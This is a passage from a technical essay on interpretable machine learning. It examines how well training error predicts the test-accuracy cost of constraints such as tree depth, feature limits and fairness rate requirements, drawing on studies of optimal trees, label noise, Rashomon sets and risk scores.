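With two features, the optimal tree's lead in accuracy was almost the same in training and test. This was true even with 100 cases, when both trees were more than 14 points less accurate in test than in training.

Training and test results agree less well when there are more features. With 12 features, the optimal tree still leads by three points on the training data, but by less than one point on the test data. Its accuracy drops by 9.8 points from training to test, compared with 7.6 for the greedy tree, so it overfits more in this setting. This fits the theory, since each added feature gives the exact search more splits to choose from.

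(He states that the runs with more features used 100 cases, but the two-feature results in that experiment are identical to the 200-case results in the table. He also reports test accuracies of 78.6%, 84.6% and 90.0% for the optimal tree in what should be one setting, with 100 noise-free cases and two features. Comparisons within one of his experiments are therefore safer than comparisons between them.)

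He then changed up to 25% of the training labels, with 100 cases and two features. The optimal tree's test accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1% and the greedy tree's from 87.3% to 84.6%. The optimal tree's lead in training shrank from 3.1 to 1.9 points, while its lead on the clean test labels barely changed, from 2.7 to 2.5. If the test labels were as noisy as the training labels, the 2.5-point lead would be between 1.2 and 1.9 points. The training comparison therefore got the optimal tree's lead about right or slightly overstated it.

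He puts more weight on a third kind of tree, which uses slanted splits like the true tree. At 25% noise, it fitted 76.4% of the noisy training labels, while the true tree fits only 75.0%. Its test accuracy was 95.7%. He concludes that high training accuracy need not mean overfitting. However, a model that fits the training labels better than the truth does has fitted some of the noise, and here that coincided with a loss of 4.3 points on new cases. Mild overfitting is a fairer description. He also found these trees with a heuristic, so those in the noisy runs may not have been optimal.

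The trees with slanted splits do help with the cost of a constraint, if we treat "split on one feature at a time" as the constraint. With 200 cases, they beat the optimal one-feature trees by 7.1 points in training and 9.5 points in test. With 1,600 cases, the figures were 9.7 and 10.3. Here the training comparison understates the cost. The slanted trees made almost no mistakes, so chance had little room to flatter them, and the constrained trees had the larger gap. (The comparison isn't exact, because the slanted trees had two splits and the others up to three.)

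Overfitting remains a concern despite these experiments, because their size limits were based on the known size of the true tree, which left the search few spare splits. An analyst with real data has to choose the limit without knowing the true size. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), which also adds noise to synthetic data, finds that optimal trees are no more sensitive to noise than greedy ones if the analyst tunes them properly. With a fixed size limit and no tuning, optimal trees can overfit more than greedy ones.

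Even when tree size is tuned, minimizing training error may not give the best test accuracy. *MAPTree* (2023) generated labels from 20 random trees and flipped up to 25% of the training labels. Its method searches for the tree with the highest posterior probability, which balances fit to the data against a prior belief about which trees are likely. The trees it found had higher test accuracy than both greedy trees and trees chosen for optimal training performance, across the training sizes and noise levels tested.

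### From noisy labels to simpler models

Many outcomes that people want to predict, such as whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, are partly random. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in four steps that this randomness leads analysts to simpler models, and that these are often as accurate as complex ones.

Adding noise to the labels raises the variance of the loss. If each yes/no label flips with probability $\rho$ below one half, a model with true error $L$ on the original labels has error $(1-2\rho)L+\rho$ on the noisy ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, a model that was wrong on 10% of cases is wrong on 26%. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, so its variance is the error times one minus the error, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 in this example.

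Next, higher variance loosens the bound on the generalisation gap. Let $R$ be the number of models in the true Rashomon set and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of the loss among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each of these models satisfies

$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{R}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{R}{\delta}}$$

If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the square-root term in the bound grows by about 46%. The bound can loosen without the gap widening, so experiments are needed to show that the gap grows.

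They fitted greedy trees to four real datasets, chose the depth by cross-validation, and then flipped up to 25% of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level. At a fixed depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew with the noise. When they repeated cross-validation at each noise level, it picked shallower trees as the noise rose. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, behaved the same way and used fewer trees with more noise. This is the third step, in which an analyst sees a wide gap and moves to a simpler model class.

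Only held-out data can prompt this move, because a smaller class never has a lower best training error.

The last step concerns the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a class whose training error is within a stated margin of the best. The experiments used 19 datasets, 14 for decision trees of depth one to seven and six for linear models with one to four features, so one dataset must appear in both groups. As the class grew, the number of good models grew more slowly than the number of bad ones, and the ratio fell. The researchers also prove this result for trees under assumptions about the leaves and the features. They infer that a simpler class is more likely to contain an even simpler model that does well. But the ratio counts models by their training error, so a high ratio shows only that a further constraint would probably raise training error little.

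Noise also shrinks the difference in error between two models. The added $\rho$ in the formula for the noisy error is the same for both models and cancels, so the true increase in error from a constraint is multiplied by $1-2\rho$. Flipping labels doesn't change how often the two models' predictions differ, so the standard error of a paired comparison on new cases stays about the same. With 25% noise, a two-point increase becomes one point, and an analyst needs about four times as many cases to detect it.

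Noise may also make near-optimal models disagree more often. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average disagreement between distinct sets of predictions in the Rashomon set. For a best training error of $\hat L$ and a tolerance of $\theta$, the limit is $2(\hat L+\theta)(1-\hat L-\theta)+2\theta$. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 13% of cases when the best training error is 5%, and 40% when it is 25%. In their experiments on 12 datasets, the measured disagreement also tended to rise as they added noise, which makes a small difference in training error harder to trust.

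### Label noise as a stronger penalty

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, work out how much simpler the best model becomes. Suppose a method minimizes the error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the complexity $C(f)$, such as the number of leaves. On noisy labels, it minimizes $(1-2\rho)L(f) + \rho + \lambda C(f)$ on average. Dropping the constant $\rho$ and dividing by $1-2\rho$ doesn't change which model wins, so the method is really minimizing

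$$L(f) + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}\,C(f)$$

on the original labels. Noise of 10% acts like a penalty 1.25 times as large, and noise of 25% doubles it. For the COMPAS recidivism data, they chose a penalty of 0.0077 per leaf by cross-validation, or 0.77 mistakes per 100 cases. With 30% noise, it acts like a penalty of 1.9 mistakes. This result covers any method that counts mistakes and penalizes complexity, including SLIM. It doesn't cover RiskSLIM, since the algebra fails for the logistic loss.

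The formula was tested with sparse optimal trees on four recidivism and four credit datasets, with 0 to 30% added noise. As the noise rose, the number of leaves fell, broadly as predicted. Test accuracy on the original labels stayed stable, and the difference between training and test accuracy tended to shrink.

The experiments' designs differ, which can explain why this result seems to contradict the widening gap in the earlier one. Semenova and colleagues fixed the depth and fitted each tree to one draw of flipped labels. Boner and colleagues kept the penalty fixed, which allowed the tree to shrink, and joined 250 noisy copies of the data into one large dataset. At the highest noise level, about 30% of the copies of each case have the wrong label, with little variation between cases. The correct label nearly always has a clear majority, so a tree can't gain by fitting the flipped labels.

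Their experiment therefore shows how noise acts as a penalty but not how it affects optimism. A real dataset contains only one draw of the noise, and a search can fit whatever pattern those errors happen to form. They acknowledge that, with few cases, the best tree for a single draw may differ from the one their theorem describes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noisy data protect an optimal tree from overfitting.

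### From simulated problems to real ones

The choice of settings can decide the result of a simulation. Hastie and colleagues were responding to simulations by Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, in which best subset selection generally beat both the lasso and forward stepwise selection. Those simulations used SNRs of roughly 2 to 10, where a perfect model would explain between 67% and 91% of the variance. In the experience of Hastie and colleagues, models of noisy observational data rarely explain 50%, and 20% may be more typical. (The poor result for forward stepwise selection had another cause. The earlier study had chosen its number of features with AIC, which doesn't correct for the search, instead of with validation data.)

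Analysts don't know the SNR of a real problem, but they can estimate it roughly from the share of variance that a model explains on held-out cases. If a good model explains only 10% or 20%, these simulations suggest that a lower training error from a more thorough search is weak evidence of a better model.

The simulated truth also suits some constraints unusually well. If exactly five features matter, a limit of five features loses no signal, provided the search finds them. In real data, many features may each matter a little, and a limit then removes real signal. Hastie and colleagues included one pattern in which the coefficients shrink gradually toward zero instead of dropping to it abruptly. That covers one form of the problem, but invented coefficients can't show how much a limit would reduce accuracy in a particular hospital.

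Artificial label noise is also more uniform than real noise. Flipping every label with the same probability doesn't change how the models rank by true error, which is why the penalty formula works. But if a clinic records outcomes less reliably for older patients, the noise can change the ranking, so that the best model for the recorded outcomes isn't the best for the actual ones. Held-out data from the same clinic would have the same kind of errors, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

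A simulation is most useful when it copies the problem at hand. The parametric bootstrap, a standard technique, keeps the real features and draws new outcomes from the fitted constrained model, so that the true model satisfies the constraint. The analyst then refits both the constrained and the free model to each simulated dataset and records how much the constraint raises training error. If rises as large as the real one are common, chance could explain the real one. This test relies on the constrained model having roughly the right amount of noise. Like the simulation that Tibshirani and Rosset used to estimate excess optimism, it is too slow for a solver that runs for hours.

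## What benchmarks on real data show

Public datasets contain the uneven noise and correlated features that researchers must build into a simulation, but a model's true error on them can only be estimated. On these datasets, a short scoring system usually performs about as well on new cases as on its training data. The difference between two models in training is a less reliable guide to their difference on new cases, especially when there are only a few hundred training cases.

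### Six risk scores

Ustun and Rudin fitted a RiskSLIM score with at most five features to each of six public datasets. The scores predict high income, malignant breast lesions, poisonous mushrooms, rearrest, spam emails and customers' responses to a bank's telemarketing.

| Dataset | Cases | Training AUC | Cross-validated AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32,561 | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.006 |
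| Mammography | 961 | 0.849 | 0.843 | 0.006 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| Rearrest | 22,530 | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.004 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.007 |
| Telemarketing | 41,188 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.000 |

On all six problems, the training AUC is at most 0.007 above the cross-validated AUC, and both put the problems in the same order of difficulty.

The differences do not shrink steadily as the data grow. The census score loses as much as the mammography score, although it had 34 times as many cases, and a five-item score can hardly overfit 32,561 records by that much. Unfinished searches may explain part of the loss. Cross-validation needs a separate search for each fold, and the solver left an optimality gap of 9.7% even on the full census data, so it may have found worse scores for some folds.

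A gap of 0.006 is small when judging one score but large enough to matter when comparing two. On the mammography data, the crude rescale-and-round method beat RiskSLIM by 0.003 in cross-validation, half the size of that gap. With 961 cases split about evenly between the two outcomes, an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.013. Two scores tested on the same cases share much of that error, but a difference of 0.003 is still weak evidence that one is better.

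Ustun and Rudin care most about calibration, because a risk score is supposed to give risks that people can act on. They group the cases by total score and compute

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{n}\,\lvert p_s - \bar p_s\rvert$$

where $n_s$ cases have the total $s$, $p_s$ is the risk that the score assigns to them and $\bar p_s$ is the share that turned out positive. A score that gave everyone the average risk would do very well on this measure, which is one reason to report the AUC too.

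On the mammography data, the calibration error was 3.1% in training and 5.0% in cross-validation. Smaller groups could produce this rise even without overfitting. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and has five equally common totals, each with a true risk of 20% or 80%. Among all 961 cases, about 192 have each total, and the observed risk typically misses the true risk by 2.3 points through chance. A test fold has only 192 cases, so about 38 have each total and the typical miss is 5.2 points. Misses in opposite directions do not cancel, because the formula adds up absolute differences. Calibration errors are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size.

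The finding that very simple models can do well predates these methods. In 1993, Robert Holte tested a classifier that picks a single feature and predicts the most common outcome for each value of that feature. On most of his datasets, its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of the decision trees of the time.

### Two comparisons on eleven datasets

Measuring how much a constraint reduces accuracy requires training and test results for two models. Günlük, Kalagnanam and colleagues (2018) report these results for trees of several shapes on eleven datasets in *Optimal Decision Trees for Categorical Data via Integer Programming*. Their solver looks for the tree with the fewest training mistakes, and each split can divide the values of a categorical feature into any two groups, such as "married or has a domestic partner" and everything else. They drew 30 random training sets of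 up to 600 cases from each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results.

The table shows their accuracies as increases in error, in percentage points. One pair of columns shows the increase from limiting the solver's trees to depth two instead of three. The other shows the increase from replacing the solver's depth-three tree with a greedy CART tree of at most the same depth. A negative number means the restricted or greedy tree did better.

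| Dataset | Training cases | Depth 2, not 3: training | Depth 2, not 3: test | Greedy, not solver: training | Greedy, not solver: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census sample | 600 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 4.4 | −1.6 |
| Breast cancer | 600 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Chess endgames | 600 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mushrooms | 600 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 600 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
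| Robots 1 | 389 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| Robots 2 | 389 | 0.7 | −14.2 | 0.9 | −15.6 |
| Robots 3 | 389 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Congressional votes | 392 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Heart scans | 241 | 6.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Student drinking | 356 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Training error rose in all 22 comparisons, but test error rose in only 11, fell in ten and stayed the same in one. In the 12 comparisons where training error rose by less than three points, test error rose in five, so a small rise in training error was no better than chance at predicting a rise in test error.

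Large rises in training error were a more reliable guide to test error, but not always a correct one. The depth limit raised training error by more than seven percentage points on the chess, tic-tac-toe and first robot datasets, and between two thirds and nine tenths of each rise carried over to test error. On the heart data, training error rose by 6.3 points but test error did not rise. The whole dataset has only 267 cases. If the two trees disagree on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the result is compatible with a small true rise in test error but hardly with one of 6.3 points.

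The second robot dataset is the most extreme. A robot counts as positive when exactly two of its six attributes have their first value, a pattern that no shallow tree can express. About 67% of the robots are negative, and the depth-two tree does no better than predicting "negative" for all of them. The depth-three tree gains another 0.7 points of training accuracy but loses 14.2 points of test accuracy. This loss is larger than ordinary overfitting would cause, because the 432 cases are every possible combination of the six attributes. If positives are overrepresented among a group's training cases, they must be underrepresented among its test cases. The training and test cases are not independent draws, so the test error is too high.

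Excluding that dataset, the depth limit raised training error by 4.7 points on average and test error by 1.9. Greedy search raised training error by about 3.5 points and test error by 0.6. In both comparisons, training error correctly predicted the direction of the average change in test error but greatly overstated its size.

Some of the depth-three searches were probably unfinished. These comparisons allowed the solver 30 minutes, but in separate timing runs with 600 cases it took more than an hour on the chess data and hit its two-hour limit on the census and breast cancer data. A longer search could only have increased the training error added by the depth limit.

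The greedy trees and the solver's trees differ in when they stop splitting as well as in how they search. CART could stop before depth three, whereas the solver used any split that removed a training mistake. On the census sample, the greedy tree had 81.4% training accuracy and 80.8% test accuracy, while the solver's tree had 85.8% and 79.2%.

Another comparison restricts each split to separating one value of a category from the rest. On the census sample, this restriction raised the training error of depth-three trees by 3.9 points but their test error by only 0.3. On the breast cancer data, it raised training error by 2.6 points and lowered test error by 1.6. Günlük and colleagues attribute the difference between the training and test results to the large number of ways to group the values of a feature such as occupation, and they recommend restricting the permitted groupings when a category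 has many values. There are 8,191 ways to divide 14 values into two groups, only 14 of which separate one value from the rest.

(The paper also reports that this requirement raised error on the chess data by about nine points in both training and testing. That can't be right. The chess features have two or three values each, so singling out one value already allows every possible split. The supposedly optimal tree was also less accurate in training than the greedy tree of the same depth, 84.9% against 90.4%. This casts some doubt on the other single-value figures.)

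A depth limit can also greatly reduce test accuracy, and comparing only shallow trees will not show the loss. On tic-tac-toe, the solver's trees, whose shape was chosen by cross-validation, reached a test accuracy of 78.6% with about seven leaves. Greedy trees with no depth limit reached 92.8% with about 40 leaves. On the second robot dataset, the solver's trees reached 67.4% with five leaves, and the greedy trees reached 96.3% with 46.

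### The same trees with more cases

Günlük and colleagues also varied the number of training cases while keeping the shape of the tree fixed. These are the accuracies of depth-three trees, in percent:

| Training cases | Census: training | Census: test | Chess: training | Chess: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.6 | 71.9 | 96.4 | 90.0 |
| 200 | 90.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| 400 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
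| 600 | 85.7 | 79.2 | 93.9 | 93.7 |

With 100 census cases, a decision tree small enough to read at a glance had a training accuracy of 95.6%, but it was less accurate on new cases than always predicting "low income", which would be right about 75% of the time. The gap between training and test accuracy was still 6.5 points with 600 cases. On the chess data it had fallen to 0.2 points.

The chess trees have an advantage because their splits have far fewer options and their low error makes the training error vary less from sample to sample. An analyst therefore cannot tell from depth alone how many cases are enough. The census sample comes from the same source as the 32,561 records behind the RiskSLIM score, whose training and cross-validated AUC differed by 0.006. The census trees had far fewer cases, and their splits could group the values of a category freely.

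An analyst with 600 cases can check whether training error is reliable for comparing models by refitting the models on 200 and 400 of those cases and plotting training and held-out error against sample size. If the two curves are still moving toward each other, as on the census sample in the table, the comparison is not yet reliable. If they have met, as on the chess data, more cases would change little.

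### Optimal and greedy trees on 109 datasets

Eleven small datasets are not enough to tell whether the better training fit from a more thorough search carries over to new data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026) compares optimal and greedy trees on 109 datasets of 250 to 100,000 cases each. Both methods used the same data, with numeric features cut at ten quantiles, and five-fold cross-validation within the training data determined the size of each tree.

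Optimal trees were more accurate on new cases than greedy trees with the same depth limit, by an average of 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. If both methods choose from the same splits and nobody tunes the size, an optimal tree can't have lower training accuracy than a greedy one with the same depth limit. These averages show that part of that training advantage carries over to new cases.

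The advantage is weaker under other conditions. With the original numeric features, the solver finished 92 of the datasets within 24 hours each, and the optimal trees led by an average of 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four. These leads are about as large as before, but they were not statistically significant in the study's rank test. When both methods aimed for balanced accuracy, the optimal trees led by an average of 0.9 points at depth five, but the greedy trees ranked higher on the typical dataset. This happened because the greedy trees won by a few points on many datasets, while the optimal trees won by a lot on a few. An analyst therefore can't tell from an average lead of a point or two which tree is better for a particular dataset.

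Optimal trees lose their lead once greedy trees can grow freely. CART with no depth limit had the highest average test accuracy, slightly above optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about optimal trees, mainly because some gave both methods the same depth limit and others limited only the optimal trees. If a person has to read the tree, the relevant comparison is between trees of equal size.

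The optimal tree's advantage over the greedy tree also disappears when training data are scarce and nobody tunes the size of the tree. The study trained trees of depth three on growing samples from three large datasets, covering electricity prices, forest cover and particle physics. On small samples without tuning, the optimal tree did worse on new cases than the greedy tree of the same depth. With tuning, the optimal tree did better at every sample size, though tuning made less difference as the samples grew.

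More data did not help the depth-limited greedy tree catch up with the optimal tree. Beyond some sample size, extra cases no longer change the feature and threshold the greedy tree chooses at each split. With a large sample, the optimal tree's lead on the training data is therefore mostly a real difference and not luck. On 10,000 cases from the electricity data, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with more than 100.

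An earlier version of the study covered 165 datasets, some with as few as 40 cases. It found that tuning helped by one percentage point or more, about as much as the optimal tree's entire advantage. It also found that, with fewer than a few hundred cases, optimal trees did better on new data when the fitting objective added a penalty for leaves whose cases are almost evenly split between the outcomes than when it only maximized training accuracy.

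With more cases, plain training accuracy is hard to beat as an objective. The study fitted optimal trees of depth four to the 109 datasets, using several objectives. Trees that maximized training accuracy did significantly better on new cases than trees that minimized Gini impurity or entropy, the standard measures of how mixed a leaf is. Another objective corrects for luck in small leaves by counting the error of a leaf with $n$ cases and $m$ mistakes as $(m+1)/(n+2)$. A leaf with no mistakes then has an assumed error of 25% if it has two cases and about 1% if it has 100. This correction made no significant difference when the size of the tree was also chosen from the data.

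Greedy trees need Gini impurity or entropy because they choose one split at a time, and a useful split may not reduce the number of mistakes right away. Suppose a split divides a group that is 30% positive into two groups that are 10% and 45% positive. The tree still predicts "negative" for both groups, so the number of mistakes stays the same, and a greedy search based on mistakes finds no improvement. Gini impurity falls, so a search that uses it can continue. An exact solver optimizes the whole tree at once, so it doesn't need Gini impurity or entropy.

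The study also combines accuracy and size in one measure, the average test error over trees of one to 16 leaves, and optimal trees do significantly better on it. This measure slightly understates the test error of both methods because, when a larger tree has lower test accuracy than a smaller one, the study uses the smaller tree's result for both, so the test data partly determine the tree size.

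### Why wider search sometimes hurts

In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (1995), Ross Quinlan and Mike Cameron-Jones found that, on many real datasets, searching more widely for classification rules produced rules that fitted the training data better but predicted new cases worse. Jensen and Cohen later explained this by the role of luck in which candidate rule scores best on the training data.

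These results can be consistent with the ones for optimal trees, because the two searches limit chance fits differently. A search for single rules can return a rule that covers very few cases. Suppose outcomes are coin tosses and every candidate rule covers ten cases. A given rule has about a 0.1% chance of being right on all ten. A search through 100 candidates will find a perfect rule about 9% of the time, and a search through 100,000 will find about 98. The rules from the wider search look better on the training data but predict new cases no better.

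A leaf of a shallow tree usually covers many more cases than a rule does, since the tree has to classify every case and a rule picks out only a few. If a depth-three tree divides 10,000 cases evenly, each leaf holds 1,250, and chance rarely moves its share of positives by more than three percentage points. With 100 cases, each leaf holds about 12, and chance can move that share much further, as it can for rules. This fits Günlük and colleagues' census results, where the solver's trees overfitted badly with 100 cases and less with each larger sample.

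Tuning explains the rest. The 109-dataset study uses held-out cases to choose the maximum size of the tree the solver may build. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed a related remedy called layered search, which starts with a greedy search, widens it in steps and stops when a criterion indicates that more searching is unlikely to help. It often gave more accurate rules than either a greedy or a moderately wide search. In both cases, something other than the training fit limits how extensively the procedure searches for a good fit.

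Tuning the free and constrained models in the same way also removes much of the bias toward the free one, but the comparison then depends on held-out cases, not just training error.

### Datasets where many models are nearly equal

Semenova and colleagues studied whether the size of the Rashomon set is related to performance on new cases. They fitted five kinds of model to each of 38 public classification datasets. The models, which range from simple to very flexible, were logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient boosted trees and support vector machines with curved class boundaries.

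Measuring the Rashomon set of all five kinds of model together is impossible, so they used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in. For every fold of every dataset, they drew 250,000 such trees at random. The Rashomon ratio is the share of these trees whose training error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of the five methods reached.

Large ratios were around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ percent, and small ones were $10^{-40}$ percent or less. They are this small largely because a tree can be labeled in so many ways. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so with two outcomes there are $2^{128}$ possible labelings. The researchers chose the splits at random but gave each leaf the label most common in the training data that reached it, so each sampled tree represents roughly one labeling in $2^{128}$, or $3 \times 10^{-37}$ percent. A ratio of $10^{-37}$ percent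 therefore means that about a third of the random choices of splits gave a good tree once the leaves were labeled this way. At $10^{-40}$ percent, only about one in 3,000 did.

On every dataset with a large ratio, the five methods reached training accuracies within about five points of one another, and each method's test accuracy was within about five points of its training accuracy. When the ratio was small, all five methods were accurate and generalized well on some datasets, but differed widely or overfitted on others.

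Semenova and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ratio can be small on an easy problem. Strongly correlated features can shrink it artificially. A class that includes many useless models can also shrink it, because they increase the total number of models without increasing the number of good ones.

The study therefore supports a one-way inference. A large ratio is a good sign that training performance will carry over, and a small one says little. The published version, by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turns this into a cheap test. An analyst runs several standard methods and, if they perform about equally well without overfitting, has some reason to expect that a simple model could match them and that the long search for one is worth starting. This relies on the reverse inference, from similar performance to a large set, which the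 38 datasets support less well. (Noise in the outcomes can also make the set large, as the simulations with flipped labels suggested.)

Agreement within five points is too coarse a test to measure how much accuracy a constraint loses. If all five methods are between 80% and 84% accurate, a scoring system that meets a hospital's requirements may be as good as the best of them or four points worse, and the test gives the same result in both cases. It helps an analyst decide whether to look for a constrained model, but not whether to accept the loss in accuracy once the solver has found one.

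The same researchers propose using the Rashomon ratio to choose the size of a tree. They fitted trees of depth one to seven to each of the 38 datasets and plotted training error against the ratio. As depth grew, training error first fell while the ratio stayed about the same or rose. Then training error hardly changed while the ratio dropped steeply. They call the turning point the Rashomon elbow. It is the class of trees with the largest ratio among those whose training error is about as low as that of the deepest trees. They found that choosing this class often worked well on new data.

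The elbow depends on what "about as low" means, and on small datasets training error can keep falling because the model is fitting noise. On Günlük and colleagues' heart data, a third level of splits lowered the solver's training error by 6.3 points but raised its test error by 0.7. An analyst who kept adding depth while training error fell by more than a point or two would have gone one level too far. The elbow is more useful with larger samples, where training error is unlikely to drop several points by chance.

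### Listing every good tree

For shallow trees, analysts no longer have to estimate the size of the Rashomon set by sampling. TreeFARMS, which Rui Xin, Chudi Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2022, lists every tree whose training error plus a penalty per leaf is within a chosen margin of the best. SORTeD (2025) produces these trees from best to worst on that objective, so stopping it early still yields the best ones. PRAXIS (2026) is another tool for the same purpose.

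A program can build such a list because, once a tree splits the cases, the best way to continue on one side doesn't depend on what happens on the other. The program can therefore store a proven lower limit on the objective for each group of cases it meets. If the limits for the two sides of a split add up to more than the margin allows, the program can skip every tree with that split at that point, since none of them belongs on the list.

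The list makes some constraints quick to study. An analyst who wants a tree that never uses age can delete the trees that use it and find the best objective among the rest. This shows exactly how much the constraint worsens the training objective, without another search. If no tree remains, the constraint worsens it by more than the margin. The analyst can try ten constraints this way in a few minutes, but the one that worsens the objective least will then look better than it is.

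The guarantee that no tree is missing is a stronger form of the certificate of optimality, but it also covers only the training data, so the listed trees still need testing on held-out cases.

It is much easier to measure how the listed trees do as a group on held-out cases than to rank them. Suppose any two listed trees disagree on 5% of cases and the trees' true errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. With 1,000 validation cases, chance adds a further spread of about 0.5 points to the measured errors. The correlation between these errors and the same trees' errors on another 1,000 cases would be only about 0.2, so the best tree in the validation data will often be an ordinary one in the test data. With 100,000 cases in each set, the correlation would be about 0.96.

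A 2025 study of medical-imaging models found that, among nearly equal models, a model's rank on validation data was a poor guide to its rank on test data. The models were neural networks, which can differ from one another in many more ways than shallow trees can, so validation rank may be a better guide for comparing a list of shallow trees.

An analyst can avoid ranking trees by splitting the listed trees into those that meet a requirement and those that break it, then comparing the two groups' average error on held-out cases. The analyst doesn't use those cases to choose a best tree, so lucky selection doesn't bias the comparison, and averaging over many trees removes some of the noise from any single tree. The result is the typical difference in error between the groups, which may not match the difference between their best trees.

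## Requirements that are themselves measured on data

A requirement on a model's form, such as a limit of five features, narrows the class of models before anyone sees the data, and a model that meets it will meet it on any data. A requirement on error rates, such as missing strokes equally often in men and women, rules out models based on their results on the training sample, so a model can meet it there and fail it on new cases.

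Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use "rate constraints" to mean limits on how often a model makes a given decision or mistake. They contrast these with monotonicity requirements, which prevent a prediction from falling when a given feature rises. They impose monotonicity through inequalities between pairs of the model's parameters, with no reference to the data. One of their Google classifiers has 148,800 such inequalities, all of which hold automatically on the test data.

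Take a rule that the miss rates of groups $a$ and $b$ may differ by at most $\tau$. With $\hat r$ for a rate on the training sample and $r$ for the true rate, there are two sets of permitted models:

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \{f : |\hat r_a(f) - \hat r_b(f)| \le \tau\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}^{*} = \{f : |r_a(f) - r_b(f)| \le \tau\}$$

The solver searches $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$, but the analyst cares about $\mathcal{F}^{*}$. The rise in training error therefore estimates only how much error increases from meeting the rule on this sample. The solver may return a model outside $\mathcal{F}^{*}$, and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ may leave out the best model in $\mathcal{F}^{*}$.

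### The smallest group sets the precision

A rate $r$ measured on $n_g$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n_g}$, where $n_g$ counts only the cases the rate applies to. For a group's miss rate, $n_g$ is the number of positive cases in the group. A miss rate of 20% has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points with 42 positive cases, 3.0 points with 179, and 2.2 points with 345.

Those are the numbers of positive cases for one group in an experiment that Cotter and colleagues ran on Adult, a larger extract of the 1994 census data. An overall error of 14% on the whole training set of 34,189 cases has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the group's rate is more than ten times as noisy as the overall error.

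This noise can make it look as though a model can meet a requirement without any increase in error when it can't. Suppose a model misses 10% of the positive cases in a large group and 20% in a small one, and the rule allows a difference of five points, so the model breaks the rule. If the sample contains 42 positive cases from the small group, the model will miss six or fewer of them about 24% of the time, and then it passes. If the search can choose among ten such models, all equally accurate and with independent mistakes on those 42 cases, it has a 93% chance of finding one that passes. The analyst then sees a model that meets the rule with no increase in training error, but the true difference is still ten points. Requirements on form usually raise training error more than they raise test error, so the bias here can run the other way.

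The finite-class bound applies to each group's rate separately, with the number of cases in that group in place of $n$. For the 7.6 trillion five-feature census scores, the bound puts every training error within 2.3 points of the true error when there are 32,561 cases, but it puts a rate measured on 345 cases only within 22 points of the true rate. A class can therefore be simple enough for accurate estimates of error but far too complex for accurate estimates of a rate in a small group.

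Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, prove a related result for demographic parity, the requirement that a model select people from two groups at the same rate. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference in selection rates on the training data, $\Delta$ the true difference, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the two groups' shares of the population. Then

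$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \left(\frac{1}{p_0}+\frac{1}{p_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa + \ln 2}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much information the fitted model carries about the features and group memberships in the training data. (They compute $\hat\Delta$ with the true shares rather than the observed ones, which removes a further source of noise.) For a finite class, $\kappa$ never needs to exceed $\ln|F|$, so the formula gives numbers for the census scores. The last column comes from applying the finite-class bound to each group in turn and adding the two margins, at 95% confidence.

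| Smaller group's share | Cases in it, out of 32,561 | Zamani and colleagues' bound | Finite-class bound, group by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,280 | 8.6 points | 6.5 points |
| 10% | 3,256 | 24 points | 9.6 points |
| 1% | 326 | Over 100 points | 25 points |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since one limits the average discrepancy and the other a discrepancy that is exceeded at most 5% of the time. As the smaller group shrinks, the information-theoretic bound in the third column grows in proportion to $1/p$, while the bound in the last column grows only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$. The information-theoretic bound is therefore much too pessimistic when the group is rare and the class of models is small. Its advantage is that it still holds if an analyst looks at the parity figures, changes the model and looks again. The information from each round adds to $\kappa$, and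 the formula applies to whichever version the analyst finally picks.

Zamani and colleagues also note that a learning method's training parity figure can be wrong for the population even if the method reveals almost nothing about who belonged to which group in the training data. This can happen because the model may have overfitted the other features.

### What happened to error and what happened to the rates

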